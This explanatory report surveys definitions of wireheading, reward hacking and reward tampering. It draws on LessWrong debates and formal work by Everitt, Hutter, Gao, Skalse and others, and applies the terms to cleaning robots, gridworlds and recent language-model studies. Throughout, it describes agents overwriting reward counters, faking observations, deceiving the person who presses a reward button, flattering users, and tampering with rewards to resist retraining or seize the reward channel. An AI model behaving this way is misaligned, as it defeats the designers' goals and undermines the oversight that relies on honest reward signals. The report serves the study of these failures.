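In the 2012 discussion on LessWrong, Anja had proposed a definition that doesn't mention measuring devices. An agent is wireheaded if it systematically exploits a discrepancy between its true utility, calculated on reality, and its substitute utility, calculated on its model of reality. It wireheads itself if it deliberately creates or looks for such discrepancies. By this definition, Olds and Milner's rats were wireheaded but did not wirehead themselves, because the experimenters created the discrepancy.

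An agent has a substitute utility because computing power is scarce. It can't evaluate its true goal over the whole world, so it uses something that takes less computation and usually gives a similar answer. Anja added that a real program has to fetch its utility function from one place in memory and its record of events from another, and either could be corrupt.

Let w be the state of the real world and m the agent's model of it, with U the true utility and Û the substitute. The discrepancy is

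Û(m) − U(w) = [Û(m) − U(m)] + [U(m) − U(w)]

The first bracket is the error from valuing the wrong thing, and the second is the error from believing the wrong thing. Anja's definition combines them.

Suppose the cleaning robot's true utility is its owner's utility, −d, and its substitute utility is the score stored in its memory. The robot knows that the room has ten patches of dirt.

| What the robot does | True utility | Substitute utility | Discrepancy |
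|---|---|---|---|
| Cleans the floor | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Pushes the dirt under the rug | −10 | 0 | 10 |
| Covers the camera | −10 | 0 | 10 |
| Writes a million into its memory | −10 | 1,000,000 | 1,000,010 |

All three tricks are wireheading by Anja's definition. The robot has no false beliefs, so the whole discrepancy comes from the first bracket.

The trusting robot, which forgot that it had put a picture in front of its lens, has the opposite problem. Suppose its utility is minus the number of patches it believes are in the room, which is what the owner wants it to care about. It is about 92% confident that the floor is clean, so it expects 0.8 patches when there are ten. The discrepancy is 9.2, all from the second bracket. If the robot lost its record of the picture by accident, it made a mistake but didn't exploit anything. It wireheaded itself if it erased the record to feel sure of a clean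 floor, though a robot that cares about the dirt has no reason to do that.

By Armstrong's definition, covering the camera and editing the memory are also wireheading, but the rug is harder to classify. The robot has to move every patch of dirt in the room, so it affects about as much of the room as it would by cleaning. This makes the rug more like the carbon dioxide than the domes. If the camera could see only one square metre of a large room, sweeping the dirt out of that square would be much more like the domes.

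Armstrong thought Anja's definition, which is about as broad as Tyler's "utility counterfeiting", was too general. He said that it came close to making every case of Goodhart's law wireheading. Under this law, roughly, a measure stops being reliable once people aim at it. Armstrong agreed that all wireheading is an example of the law, but not that every example of the law is wireheading. He added that Anja's definition could even include the carbon dioxide case, if the AI's model left out which gases the air contained and the AI therefore counted its hot planet as a success. Boing Boing's *Wireheading* (2020), a short news item about Armstrong's attempt to define the word, gave Anja's definition, which he had rejected.

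### Divided people and unified machines

Yudkowsky's main objection to Anja was that human wireheads have conflicting desires, whereas AIs do what their programs define. In a person, the desire that wins is usually for simple pleasure, while the desires that lose are for things to be true of the outside world, or for more complicated dealings with it. Nozick's experience machine provides the complicated dealings but doesn't change the outside world. An AI that maximises its own reward register has no losing desires, so only its programmers can call the result a failure.

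A person's parts might still add up to one utility function. Suppose someone cares about pleasure, family and work, and rates each out of ten:

U = a·pleasure + b·family + c·work

The person's ratings are 5, 6 and 7 before the electrode and 10, 0 and 0 after it. If the three weights are equal, U falls from 18 to 10. If pleasure has five times the weight of each of the others, U rises from 38 to 50, and the electrode was a good choice by the person's own ranking. Whether this person is a wirehead in Anja's sense therefore depends on the weights. Few people could state their weights, and the electrode might change them.

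An AI could also be made of separate modules. *superintelligence and wireheading* considers one whose modules include one that predicts how people behave (P) and one that holds the AI's values (V). With extra computing power, P might start finding matches for its rough idea of a human everywhere and expect rocks and waterfalls to answer questions. If V went wrong in a similar way, the AI could pursue almost random values very competently, which the essay suggests might count as a form of wireheading. A more serious possibility, according to the essay, is that modules become so good at their own small jobs that they act like agents with goals.

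Random values seem a poor example of wireheading, because no part of the AI gains anything from them. But a module that pursued its own goal to the detriment of the rest of the AI would closely resemble the pleasure-seeking part of Yudkowsky's human. His contrast is sound if it is between divided and unified agents, and some machines may be divided.

Yudkowsky also doubted that programmers could express their real goal in terms of what the AI senses. His example was Conway's Game of Life, a grid of cells that turn on and off by simple rules. Small patterns called gliders travel across the grid. Suppose the programmers want as many gliders as possible, but the AI can sense only the few cells that touch its "screen". He did not think they could find any quantity on the screen that matches the number of gliders elsewhere. The AI would need a model of the whole grid and a utility function that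 counts gliders in the model, and even then a small error might let it wirehead.

Tyler answered that an agent has to calculate any utility function from its sensory inputs and internal state, because it has nothing else. This is true but does not refute Yudkowsky, because an estimate of the number of fish in a lake is still about the lake even if it is based on a few catches. Vladimir Nesov, another participant, raised a harder case for Anja's definition. A tangle of wires might reliably produce gliders in many environments without containing anything recognisable as a model of the grid. Nobody could then say what the machine's substitute utility was, or whether it had diverged from the true one.

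### What an undesigned creature wants

A participant in the 2012 discussion asked Anja what the true utility of a creature without a designer could be, if the true utility of an AI is what its designers intended. He also asked about AIs modelled on the brain, which have designers but may have no utility function that anyone wrote down.

Natural selection is one candidate. Anja had described stimulation of the brain's pleasure centre as a substitute for genetic fitness. The participant who called both diet soda drinkers and people who use birth control wireheads was applying this standard. He had read that a man could hire a surrogate mother in India for $10,000, and wondered why he wasn't spending all his money on children who carried his genes.

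Anja replied that he was a wirehead only if he considered genetic fitness his true utility function. When he asked what else it could be, someone answered that evolution had given people particular desires, and that a mother's love for her child does not depend on a wish to spread her genes. His example supports this answer, because hardly any men spend their money that way. Contraception is not always a failure even by the standard of fitness, because, as another LessWrong contributor noted, condoms prevent disease and help start relationships that might not otherwise begin.

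Alternatively, people may have no true utility. Yampolskiy writes that people have no explicit reward function and choose their goals arbitrarily, so for someone without a real goal, wireheading is "as valid an activity as anything else". He thinks that people with a cause they would never give up, such as Gandhi, are practically immune. In support, he cites a finding that more intelligent people are more likely to experiment with drugs, and says that people often take drugs after achieving a big goal such as fame. This is weak evidence, since famous people also have more money and more offers of drugs. If someone has no true utility, U(w) has no value in Anja's formula, so her definition doesn't apply to them.

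An observer might hope to find out what people want by watching what they do. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, showed that this cannot work without further assumptions. They treated behaviour as the product of a reward function and a planning method, which might be a bad one:

behaviour = planner(reward function)

Many different pairs produce the same behaviour. A man who takes heroin every day may want heroin and be good at getting what he wants, or he may want to be free of it and be very bad at that. Watching him for longer, or in more situations, does not help if both pairs predict everything he does. Armstrong and Mindermann found that a reasonable preference for simple explanations also fails to separate the true pair from others that would lead to very bad results if someone acted on them. The observer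 also needs what they call "normative" assumptions, for instance that a person's considered regret is better evidence of what they want than their behaviour during a craving.

Whether the man is a wirehead in Anja's sense depends on which pair is right, so observation alone can't settle it. Anja thought that people don't need to know their utility function exactly, because an "icky feeling" can tell them that they are acting against their real goals. That is also a normative assumption. She jokingly suggested that, if all else fails, one could give the agent a utility of 1 for whatever it brought about and 0 for everything else. Nobody could be a wirehead by that standard, because whatever an agent did would count as the best it could do.

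### Stan the Family Man and the paperclip maker

Ghatanathoah, who had argued with Tyler about pornography, defended Anja's definition with a story about Stan the Family Man. Stan loves his family and is happy when he knows they are safe. He has come to believe, wrongly, that happiness is his real goal and their safety only a means to it. A mad scientist called Master Menace kidnaps him and offers him a choice:

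- Master Menace will kill Stan's family and brainwash Stan into believing that they are alive.
- Master Menace will give Stan's family a billion dollars and brainwash Stan into believing that they are dead.

Either way, Stan will forget that he chose and will stay in the Fortress of Doom, so he can never find out the truth. He chooses to have Master Menace kill his family, and he is happy.

Ghatanathoah calls this wireheading, although no wire is involved. Stan's true utility depends on whether his family are safe, but he chose by a substitute that normally agrees with it. If Stan had been right about himself and had only ever cared about his own happiness, the same choice would have been monstrous but not wireheading. The definition compares what an agent does with what it really wants, regardless of whether it ought to want it.

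When someone asked Ghatanathoah whether eating could ever be wireheading, he imagined a man who loves sweets but has persuaded himself that nutrition is the only reason to eat, and who therefore forces down health food that he hates. Ghatanathoah accepted that this man is wireheading too, even though he gets no pleasure from it, because he follows a simplified version of what he wants.

The paperclip maker is a standard example in writing about AI risk. Its designers want a supply of paperclips, but it turns everything it can reach into paperclips. Joshua Fox and Ghatanathoah agreed that this is not wireheading. The machine's goal is to make paperclips, and it achieves that goal, so only its creators lose out. Fox said one could mistake this for wireheading by comparing the machine to a person who gives in to one simple craving.

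Whether the machine is a wirehead also depends on how it evaluates its options. In another thread, someone imagined it considering the option "set the expected number of paperclips in my model to an enormous number". A machine that responds only to the number in its model, like a thermostat, will take this option and make no paperclips. If it instead predicts the future and counts the paperclips there, it will decline, as Omohundro's chess program declines to edit its win counter. Only the first kind is a wirehead by Ghatanathoah's standard, and only if its true utility is the number of real paperclips.

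| Case | By the agent's own goal | By the goal of whatever made it |
|---|---|---|
| Stan, who loves his family | Wireheading | Wireheading |
| A hedonist who chooses an electrode | Not wireheading | Wireheading |
| A couple who use contraception | Not wireheading | Usually wireheading |
| The machine that makes paperclips | Not wireheading | Wireheading for Anja, not for Armstrong |
| A cleaning robot that values its stored score and edits it | Not wireheading | Wireheading |

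For people, the right-hand column figuratively treats natural selection as a maker with goals. Anja's and Armstrong's definitions classify the paperclip maker differently in that column because its utility function differs from its creators' goal, but it has not manipulated any measurement. Anja seems to have wanted to use both columns. She told the man with the diet soda that his own view of his goals decided the matter, but for AI she worried about discrepancies between an agent's "true purpose" and the utility function its designers had written.

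### The convinced hedonist

The hedonist in the table is the hardest case for defining wireheading by the agent's own goal. A participant asked Anja what would follow if he had electrodes put in his brain and signed a statement that the electrodes maximised his true utility function. If the statement is true, there is no discrepancy, and he is not a wirehead. Another participant thought this was absurd. In his view, any reasonable definition has to include people who stimulate their own pleasure centres because it feels good.

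Ghatanathoah answered that they were arguing about a word. He thought they could agree that it is bad to follow a simplified version of one's goals when it conflicts with the real ones. Someone who gets an electrode and then does nothing but enjoy it, he argued, is almost always making this mistake, but a depressed person who uses one to lift their mood and otherwise lives normally is not. His opponent objected that wireheading in moderation would then not count as wireheading.

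They disagreed about heroin for the same reason. The opponent said that users want to feel good, and do, so they haven't simplified anything. Ghatanathoah pointed to users who neglect their families and try to quit. He suggested that a person's true desires are the ones they recognise as their own, rather than urges that feel alien to them, though he admitted that the line is blurred and that people sometimes adopt foolish ideals. Someone else doubted that pleasure was the right description, saying that some people take heroin to feel nothing and others because they can't bear to be without it, much as people take aspirin for a headache.

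One participant said that a person who decides to maximise pleasure seems to have misjudged their own utility function. A mathematician would probably refuse a drug that produced the feeling of having proved the Riemann hypothesis, a famous unsolved problem, which suggests that mathematicians want more than the feeling. But this is evidence only about mathematicians, and it does not rule out a true hedonist.

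LessWrong's entry on wireheading gives two senses of the term. The narrow sense is artificial stimulation of the brain to experience pleasure, which includes the hedonist regardless of what he values. The expanded sense covers any method that directly maximises a good feeling but "fails to realize what we value", so whether it includes the hedonist depends on whose values "we" refers to.

Ghatanathoah better explains what is wrong with most wireheading, but his opponent is right about how to use the word. Anja's definition may exclude a man with an electrode in his pleasure centre but includes a man who miserably eats health food, so readers who have not studied it will get both cases wrong.

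### The inspector at the button

*Wireheading is in the eye of the beholder* (Armstrong, 2019), an earlier post than the one about the weather, argues that wireheading is not a natural category. Suppose some people build an AI and ask a human tester to press a button if it seems to behave well. The AI's reward depends entirely on the button, and the AI tricks the tester into pressing it. This looks like a clear case of wireheading. Now suppose that the tester is a meddlesome government inspector, and the builders want the button pressed so that he will go away. The software and its behaviour are the same, but the AI has done exactly what the builders wanted, because the button press is now the goal and not a proxy for good behaviour.

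A commenter proposed a definition that seems to avoid this. An agent wireheads if it modifies itself to gain direct access to its reward function and sets that function to its maximum, so that nothing in the outside world affects it any longer. Armstrong replied that the definition needs the extra assumption that the people concerned do not want the reward function at its maximum. The reward function is part of the world, and someone could want it in that state.

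Gordon Seidoh Worley thought the point also applied to Goodhart's law. He said that taking heroin feels to the addict like getting what they want, and that it looks like wireheading only to someone who has judged the addict's values. Armstrong mostly agreed, but noted that at other times addicts would prefer not to have the heroin. He called himself a minor news addict and said he had done things he did not want to do before, during or after doing them. An addict can therefore judge their own behavior to be wireheading.

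If Armstrong is right, calling something wireheading is like calling a dandelion a weed, which depends on what the gardener wants. An engineer can establish from a log that an AI overwrote its reward counter or deceived a tester. To call this wireheading, the engineer also has to say whose goal it defeated, and people can disagree about that even when they agree on everything in the log. The inspector, who wanted to know whether the AI was safe, could fairly say that it had wireheaded, even if its builders were pleased with what it did.

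It would also follow that an AI can't avoid wireheading in general unless its builders tell it something about what people want. Armstrong suspected that the same holds for AIs meant to have little impact on the world or to let people correct them. One reader of his later post asked why wireheading should be separated from other ways of exploiting a reward, since the remedy is always a reward function that matches the real goal. Another answered that different failures might need different remedies, as the cleaning robot's rug and its edited memory do.

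The engineer's part of the question has the same answer for every observer, and terms could be defined using that part alone. Tom Everitt told Armstrong that he had moved away from the word "wireheading" and now classified cases by what the agent tampers with.

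## A gridworld of rocks and diamonds: naming the part that is tampered with

Everitt himself had used "wireheading" a few years earlier. In 2016 he and Hutter applied it, along with "self-delusion", to the chess agent that fixes its sensor to report a reward of 1. Neither word identifies the part the agent changed, so a reader has to check the equations to learn that it was the sensor carrying the reward, not the program that judges the game or a camera that watches the board.

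### The corrupted-reward model

A year later, Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues (2017), in *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel*, treated wireheading as one case of a more general problem. They gave four examples:

- The boat in CoastRunners circles the same targets instead of finishing the race.
- A house robot finds that standing in the shower short-circuits its reward sensor, which then reports the maximum.
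- An intelligent agent hijacks its reward channel and gives itself the maximum.
- An agent that learns what its supervisor wants by watching misreads one of the supervisor's actions, and concludes that some situation is much more desirable than it is.

They used "wireheading" only for the third. Their model covers all four by giving each state s two rewards, a true reward ṙ and an observed reward r̂, which a corruption function C connects:

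r̂(s) = C_s(ṙ(s))

In the shower, C_s returns 1 whatever the true reward ṙ is. In uncorrupted states, it returns ṙ unchanged. The designers want the agent to maximise ṙ, but the agent sees only r̂, the output of C_s.

Reward corruption is a serious problem even for an agent that wants to maximise the true reward. Suppose a robot can spend each of ten steps either in the shower or baking cakes, and knows that the observed reward for one of these activities is corrupt.

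| Activity | Observed reward per step | True reward if the shower is corrupt | True reward if baking is corrupt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standing in the shower | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Baking cakes | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.2 |

The robot observes the same rewards in both worlds, so it can't learn from experience which one it is in. If it only bakes, it does as well as possible in the first world but gets 2 instead of 10 in the second. If it only showers, it gets 0 instead of 8 in the first. If it divides its time equally, it loses 4 in either world, and no other plan can guarantee a smaller loss. Everitt and colleagues proved more generally that if every true reward function and every kind of corruption is possible, no agent's worst-case loss can be less than half that of the worst agent.

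The agent therefore needs some other information about which rewards to trust. For instance, the designers might know that no corruption occurs in their own laboratory and that only a few states elsewhere are corrupt. Even with such assumptions, agents that used Bayesian reasoning to correct for the corruption could do almost as badly as possible. In some cases, it helped to give the agent richer data, or to have it choose partly at random among good options instead of always taking the one with the highest observed reward.

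The model formalizes what this report calls reward-signal corruption. It specifies how much the two rewards differ in each state, but not why. Everitt and colleagues point out that one could leave out C and specify two reward functions instead. But someone repairing the robot needs to know what caused the difference to choose between reprogramming it and waterproofing it.

### Changing what a rock is worth

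Everitt and Hutter (2019), in *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning*, supplied the missing detail. Their running example is a gridworld, a small board on which an agent moves one square at a time. The agent can push rocks and diamonds, and its task is to bring diamonds, but not rocks, to a goal area. At each step its reward is

R = (diamonds in the goal area) − (rocks in the goal area)

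To let the agent tamper with this rule, they replaced the fixed values of a diamond and a rock with two parameters:

R = θ_diamond × (diamonds in the goal area) + θ_rock × (rocks in the goal area)

Each parameter is either 1 or −1 and has its own square on the board, which flips the parameter when the agent steps on it. Another square represents the user, who sets both parameters to their intended values when the agent visits. At the start the two values are swapped, so the program rewards rocks instead of diamonds.

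The board has one diamond and two rocks. If the goal area has room for all of them, the agent's main options are:

| What the agent does | θ_diamond | θ_rock | In the goal area | Reward per step | Intended reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Avoids the user and collects rocks | −1 | 1 | Two rocks | 2 | −2 |
| Visits the user and collects the diamond | 1 | −1 | One diamond | 1 | 1 |
| Flips the diamond parameter and collects everything | 1 | 1 | One diamond, two rocks | 3 | −1 |

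An ordinary reinforcement learner flips the parameter if it has enough time left for the extra reward to make up for the detour. Everitt and Hutter call this reward function tampering. The user would still prefer this to the first option, where the agent leaves the parameters alone and collects two rocks.

One remedy, which Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed in 2007, is for the agent to score its predicted future with its current reward function. A diamond is worth −1 under the starting parameters, and the agent uses that value even when predicting what happens after a flip, so flipping gains nothing. The same reasoning stops Omohundro's chess program from editing its win counter. The bad side effect here is that the agent walks around the user and collects rocks, because it predicts that after meeting the user it would start collecting diamonds, which it currently counts as a loss.

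Everitt and Hutter also describe an agent that plans as if it will keep using its current parameters even if they are changed. It has no reason to avoid a correction, because it ignores how the correction will change its later choices. The user's square is directly below its starting position, so the agent walks through it, has its parameters corrected, and then collects the diamond as intended.

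The rules of the example forbid the agent from stepping on the parameter squares and from walking around the user. "Tampering" here therefore includes avoiding a correction, even though an agent that does so has altered nothing.

### Fake diamonds

In another version of the board, the agent sees only four squares, up and to the right of its own. Its reward is the number of diamonds in its most recent view of the goal area. Each visit to a special square adds a fake diamond to one of the four squares it sees. The fakes stay in view wherever the agent goes, so Everitt and Hutter compare them to little pictures that the agent tapes to its camera lens. A fifth visit would remove all the fakes.

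The agent does best by collecting four fakes and then visiting the goal area. If all four visible squares fall inside the goal, its reward is 4, compared with 1 for delivering the only real diamond. This is observation tampering because, as in the delusion box, the agent changes the reward function's input while the function itself still counts correctly.

Tampering with observations is hard to define. An agent that turns its head changes its camera's view, but that isn't tampering. Everitt and Hutter therefore allow an intended range of variation and count only changes outside it as tampering. They also compare the observation with the features that matter for the task, not with the state of the whole world. If they used the whole world, a camera with a picture taped over it would count as accurate, because it still shows what is in front of it.

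### Paths from an action to a reward

A causal influence diagram shows which of these changes an agent could have a reason to make. Circles represent events, squares represent the agent's decisions, and diamonds represent the quantities it wants to maximise. A solid arrow means that one thing influences another, and a dotted arrow into a decision shows what the agent knows when it decides. For the first action, A₁, the important paths are:

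| What the agent influences | Path |
|---|---|
| The world, as intended | A₁ → S₂ → R₂ |
| The reward function | A₁ → θᴿ₂ → R₂ |
| The observation | A₁ → θᴼ₂ → O₂ → R₂ |

S₂ is the state of the board after the action, O₂ is what the agent then observes, and R₂ is the reward. θᴿ₂ stands for the reward parameters and θᴼ₂ for whatever determines how the board looks to the agent.

An agent may have reason to tamper with anything on a causal path from its actions to its reward, but with nothing else. The exception is a thing that affects the reward only through the agent's own later decisions. The agent can use such a thing only as a source of information, so it would want it to be more accurate.

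A path shows only that an incentive is possible. If the reward function already gave the maximum in every state, the path through θᴿ₂ would still be there, but the agent would gain nothing by tampering. The diagram also leaves out the reward values, so it looks the same whether tampering raises the reward from 1 to 3 or lowers it.

The diagram is mainly useful for checking a proposed remedy. Schmidhuber's design replaces θᴿ₂ with θᴿ₁ in the calculation of the reward. The parameters θᴿ₁ were already in place when the agent chose A₁, so no path from the action to the reward passes through them. The diagram also shows assumptions as missing arrows. One assumption is that the reward function affects the world only through the agent's own actions. If others could read the reward function, the agent might rewrite it to convince them that it would cooperate, much as Omohundro's agent in a conflict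 might give itself a desire for revenge.

Many systems learn their reward function from a person's feedback, which the agent can also influence. It might stop the user from giving feedback while it exploits a mistake, or manipulate them into giving feedback that raises its reward. Everitt and Hutter call this feedback tampering. One way to discourage it is to have the agent use the reward function that the user would have provided if the agent had followed some harmless fixed plan, such as walking to the user and staying there. The agent then gains nothing by manipulating the real user, though it may still want more information and could even interrogate them by force to get it.

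### Everitt's tree and Gao's list

These names fit into a tree, which Everitt also set out in his comment to Armstrong:

- Reward hacking, or reward corruption: the agent gets reward without doing what the designers want.
  - Reward gaming: the agent exploits a mistake in the process that computes the reward.
  - Reward tampering: the agent changes that process.
    - Reward function tampering
    - Feedback tampering
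    - Observation tampering

Everitt said he preferred these names because people can tell roughly what they mean without looking them up. A reader can guess how "reward function tampering" differs from "observation tampering", whereas "wireheading" and "self-delusion" both need explaining. He still thought Armstrong's definition captured what people usually mean by wireheading, and restated it as tampering with the measurement of the goal.

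The AI researcher Leo Gao (2022), in *Clarifying wireheading terminology*, drew similar distinctions but attached the names differently:

1. Specification gaming, or reward hacking: the agent arranges the world so that its reward function returns a high value in a way its creators did not intend.
2. Reward function input tampering: the agent makes the reward function see what it would see in a desirable world.
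3. Reward function tampering: the agent changes the reward function. He gives meditation as a human example.
4. Wireheading: the agent tampers with the reward signal on its way to the learning algorithm, as a person does with drugs that act like dopamine.

Reward hacking covers everything in Everitt's tree, including tampering, but in Gao's list it is only the first item and excludes tampering. Suppose a company reviews 100 incidents and finds that the agent exploited a badly written test in 90 and overwrote its score in 10. Everitt would count 100 cases of reward hacking and Gao would count 90. If the company later announced that it had eliminated reward hacking, a reader using Everitt's sense would conclude, perhaps wrongly, that the overwriting had stopped too.

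Gao describes the first item as caring about the real world in the wrong way, and the other three as not caring about it. One reader would have called those three wireheading, because an agent like Hibbard's, which judges its plans by a model of the world, would avoid them all. Another reader replied that this depends on what the agent values. An agent whose values came from a language model might think highly of a plan to type a certain command and then feel "really really really amazingly good".

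### Six ways to wirehead

Majha, Sarkar and Zagami (2019), in *Categorizing Wireheading in Partially Embedded Agents*, kept "wireheading" as the general word for what Everitt calls tampering and numbered the ways to do it. An agent can overwrite a reward, an observation or a belief, or it can rewrite the rule that produces one:

| Component | Overwrites the output | Rewrites the rule |
|---|---|---|
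| Reward | 1 | 2 |
| Observation | 3 | 4 |
| Belief | 5 | 6 |

An agent's reasons for taking each of these routes depend on how its reward is computed. An agent rewarded directly for the state of the world gains nothing by falsifying what it sees, but one rewarded for its observations has an incentive to take routes 3 and 4. Hibbard's proposal to reward an agent according to its model of the world was meant to remove that incentive, but Majha and colleagues point out that it may create one for routes 5 and 6. A robot whose reward depends on believing that the floor is clean might edit the belief. Like the chess program, it has a reason to do so only if it judges the edit by the belief it would have afterwards.

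The experimenters tested the first four routes in a simulation of an agent based on AIXI. The agent explores a grid for a dispenser that pays out rewards, and one blue square lets it interfere with itself. In the first version, stepping on the square fixes every later reward at about 10¹⁶, far more than the dispenser could provide. In other versions, the square changes the reward function, the observations or the rule that produces observations. When the agent could plan far enough ahead, it consistently went to the blue square. With less computing power, it sometimes failed to notice the opportunity. The experiment confirms that such an agent will tamper once it knows of a way to do so, although the experimenters built that way into the grid.

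Majha and colleagues also conjectured that specification gaming is the only other kind of conflict between an agent's goals and its designers'. But their list doesn't cover all tampering, because it has no category for an agent that influences the person giving feedback.

### When is a proxy hackable?

A different approach is to define reward hacking without mentioning any component. Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, gave what they describe as the first formal definition. A policy is a rule for choosing actions, and J(π) is the total reward that policy π can expect. A true reward and a proxy are "hackable" if there are two policies that they rank in opposite orders:

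J_true(π) < J_true(π′) and J_proxy(π) > J_proxy(π′)

Their example is also a cleaning robot, which can clean any combination of an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen.

| True value of attic, bedroom, kitchen | Proxy value | Hackable? | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 1, 1 | 1, 1, 0 | No | The proxy never prefers a worse combination |
| 1, 1, 1 | 1, 0, 0 | Yes | The proxy prefers the attic to the other two rooms together |
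| 1, 1.5, 2 | 1, 1, 1 | No | Any two rooms are worth more than any one |
| 1, 1.5, 3 | 1, 1, 1 | Yes | The proxy prefers the attic and bedroom (2.5) to the kitchen (3) |

A designer can therefore leave things out safely only if they matter little enough compared with what remains. If the robot can act at random, even these omissions are unsafe. For example, the proxy in the first row ignores the kitchen. Suppose one policy cleans the attic half the time and does nothing else, while another cleans the attic 40% of the time and always cleans the kitchen. The proxy scores the first policy higher, 0.5 to 0.4, but the first policy's true value is 0.5, compared with 1.4 for the second.

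Skalse and colleagues proved that if the agent can choose any policy, including random ones, an unhackable proxy must either rank all policies exactly as the true reward does or be indifferent between them all. But for any finite set of policies that behave differently, useful unhackable proxies exist.

The definition is very strict, as they acknowledge. It can count a proxy as hackable because of a policy that no agent would find, and it treats the two rewards symmetrically. If a dishwashing robot could solve climate change but got no reward for it, its proxy would be hackable, even though nobody worries about that kind of failure. "Hackable" also describes a pair of reward functions, not anything an agent has done.

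Laidlaw and colleagues (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, defined reward hacking by its result. They start with a base policy, such as typical human driving, under which the proxy and the true reward are correlated. A policy optimised for the proxy is reward hacking if it earns less true reward than the base policy. Suppose a human cleaner usually leaves six of ten patches of dirt. A robot that hides all ten under the rug is reward hacking by this definition, but one that cleans eight and hides two isn't, because it leaves the room cleaner than the human does. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) adopts this definition and calls it less strict than the one by Skalse and colleagues.

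Both robots are gaming the reward in Everitt's sense, since they exploit the same mistake in the reward function, though one does less damage.

### Translating the older names

The table below applies the newer schemes to cases from earlier in this report. The numbers in the last column refer to the routes listed by Majha and colleagues.

| Case and older name | Everitt's tree | Gao's list | Majha and colleagues |
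|---|---|---|---|
| Overwriting a stored score or win counter: wireheading, counterfeit utility | Reward tampering, with no subtype of its own | Wireheading | 1 |
| Making a reward sensor always report 1: wireheading, self-delusion | Reward tampering, with no subtype of its own | Wireheading | 1 |
| Rewriting the program that counts dirt: wireheading | Reward function tampering | Reward function tampering | 2 |
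| Holding a picture in front of the camera: self-delusion, Tyler's "pornography problem" | Observation tampering | Input tampering | 3 |
| Putting small domes over barometers: Armstrong's wireheading | Observation tampering | Input tampering | No clear match |
| Erasing a record in order to believe the floor is clean: self-deception | No subtype | Not listed | 5 |
| Tricking the person who presses the reward button: wireheading | Feedback tampering | Not listed | Not listed |
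| Hiding dirt under the rug: wireheading in the widest sense | Reward gaming | Specification gaming or reward hacking | Specification gaming |
| Accepting the simpleton gambit: Tyler's narrowest wireheading | None, because the reward is genuine | None | None |

The delusion box has no row of its own because an agent can use it to tamper with either its reward or its observations.

### Usage in 2025 and 2026

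Recent writers have not settled on any of these schemes. Some treat reward hacking and specification gaming as the same thing, as *AI Finds A Way* (2026) does. It then distinguishes flawed rewards from environments with loopholes, because a designer has to fix the reward in one case and the environment in the other, but it describes the boundary as fuzzy.

Çağatan and Zhao (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents*, also use the two terms interchangeably. They adapted an older set of gridworlds for language models and compared the reward each model could observe with a hidden score for what the designers wanted. In a tomato-watering task where the agent can exploit its observations, OpenAI's GPT-5-mini averaged 13.26 in observed reward but only 3.41 on the hidden score. In a boat race, the same model kept stepping on and off one square to collect a reward. Its hidden score (12.66)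 was higher than its observed reward (9.43), so the gap between the two did not reveal the exploit, which they found by looking at the model's moves.

*Detecting Proxy Gaming in RL and LLM Alignment via Evaluator Stress Tests* (2025) uses "specification gaming" both as another name for reward hacking and as one of six kinds of reward hacking, alongside reward tampering and wireheading. Another of the six is exploiting bugs in the environment, which many people would call specification gaming. An agent that edits its own reward program seems to fit under both reward tampering and wireheading.

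Other papers do make a distinction, but not the same one. *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (2026) uses "reward hacking" for what a model learns to exploit in training and "specification gaming" for what it does once in use. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026) is closer to Everitt. It treats specification gaming and reward tampering as kinds of reward hacking, and warns that studies of one do not measure the other.

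"Wireheading" is also still in use. Africa and Ting (2025), in *Does Self-Evaluation Enable Wireheading in Language Models?*, define it as the part of reward hacking in which an agent tampers with the observation channel. They keep it separate because the remedy is to stop agents from controlling their own reward signals, not to rewrite a flawed reward function. Gao uses the word for tampering with the signal and has a different term for tampering with observations. *Satisfied, Not Solving* (2026) applies it to agents that can top up a signal that their needs are met. The agents did so and left their tasks unsolved, although solving them would have earned more. They went back to work when each top-up carried a modest penalty.

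### Moving the camera or moving the dirt

Every scheme that separates gaming from tampering needs a boundary around the process that computes the reward. Suppose the cleaning robot's camera sees only part of the floor. The robot can push the dirt a metre to the left, out of view, or push the camera a metre to the right. The photograph and the score are the same either way. Moving the dirt counts as gaming and moving the camera as observation tampering only because someone has decided that the reward process includes the camera but not the floor.

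Everitt and Hutter accept this for reward functions. Without the labels, nothing in the rules of the rocks-and-diamonds board makes the parameter squares special, and stepping on one is like throwing any other switch that affects later rewards. They also list observation tampering as one of their three kinds of tampering, but elsewhere they describe it as a kind of gaming, because the agent gives false input to a reward function that it hasn't changed.

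Skalse and colleagues call the distinction "somewhat imprecise" for another reason. If the state records what the agent has done to its sensors and memory, a reward function could penalise every kind of tampering. An agent that tampers without penalty would then be exploiting an omission in its reward function, which is gaming. This is correct in principle, but the designers would have to foresee every kind of tampering, and the penalty won't reach an agent that has already replaced the function that imposes it.

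Feedback tampering is hardest to identify when a person provides the feedback. If an assistant flatters its user and gets a high rating, it has influenced part of the process that produces its reward, which sounds like feedback tampering. But if its objective was to get high ratings, flattery exploits a flaw in the objective without tampering with the process. *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* classes such sycophancy as specification gaming.

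Everitt and Hutter discuss a property that avoids some of the argument about whether the owner counts as part of the machinery. A learning process is "uninfluenceable" if the agent's choice of action can't change what it expects the process to conclude. A robot that gets its owner to say "quiet" by asking at three in the morning has influenced the result, because it expects that answer with probability 1 instead of ½. The test still allows a robot to keep its owner awake all night to get an honest answer, since that robot expects "quiet" with probability ½.

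Component names also leave out why the agent acted. Everitt and Hutter distinguish tampering from accidents and user corrections by what started the change. But an agent that crosses a parameter square on its way to a rock also starts a change, even though the change is only a side effect. If a cleaning robot knocks its camera over by accident, its owner can put it back, but if the robot did it to improve its score, it will probably do it again. "Wireheading" at least suggests that the agent acted to improve its score, although the evidence often doesn't support that much.

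Gao partly restores motive by saying that agents which tamper don't care about the real world, but this need not be true. One of his readers pointed out that an agent could tamper with its rewards to stop training from changing its current values, and those values might concern the real world. *Advanced Artificial Agents Intervene in the Provision of Reward* describes another possible reason to tamper. An agent that gets a large reward when people are satisfied may conclude that sending the reward is what satisfied them, and nothing it observes can prove otherwise. It then takes control of its reward to pursue what it thinks they wanted.

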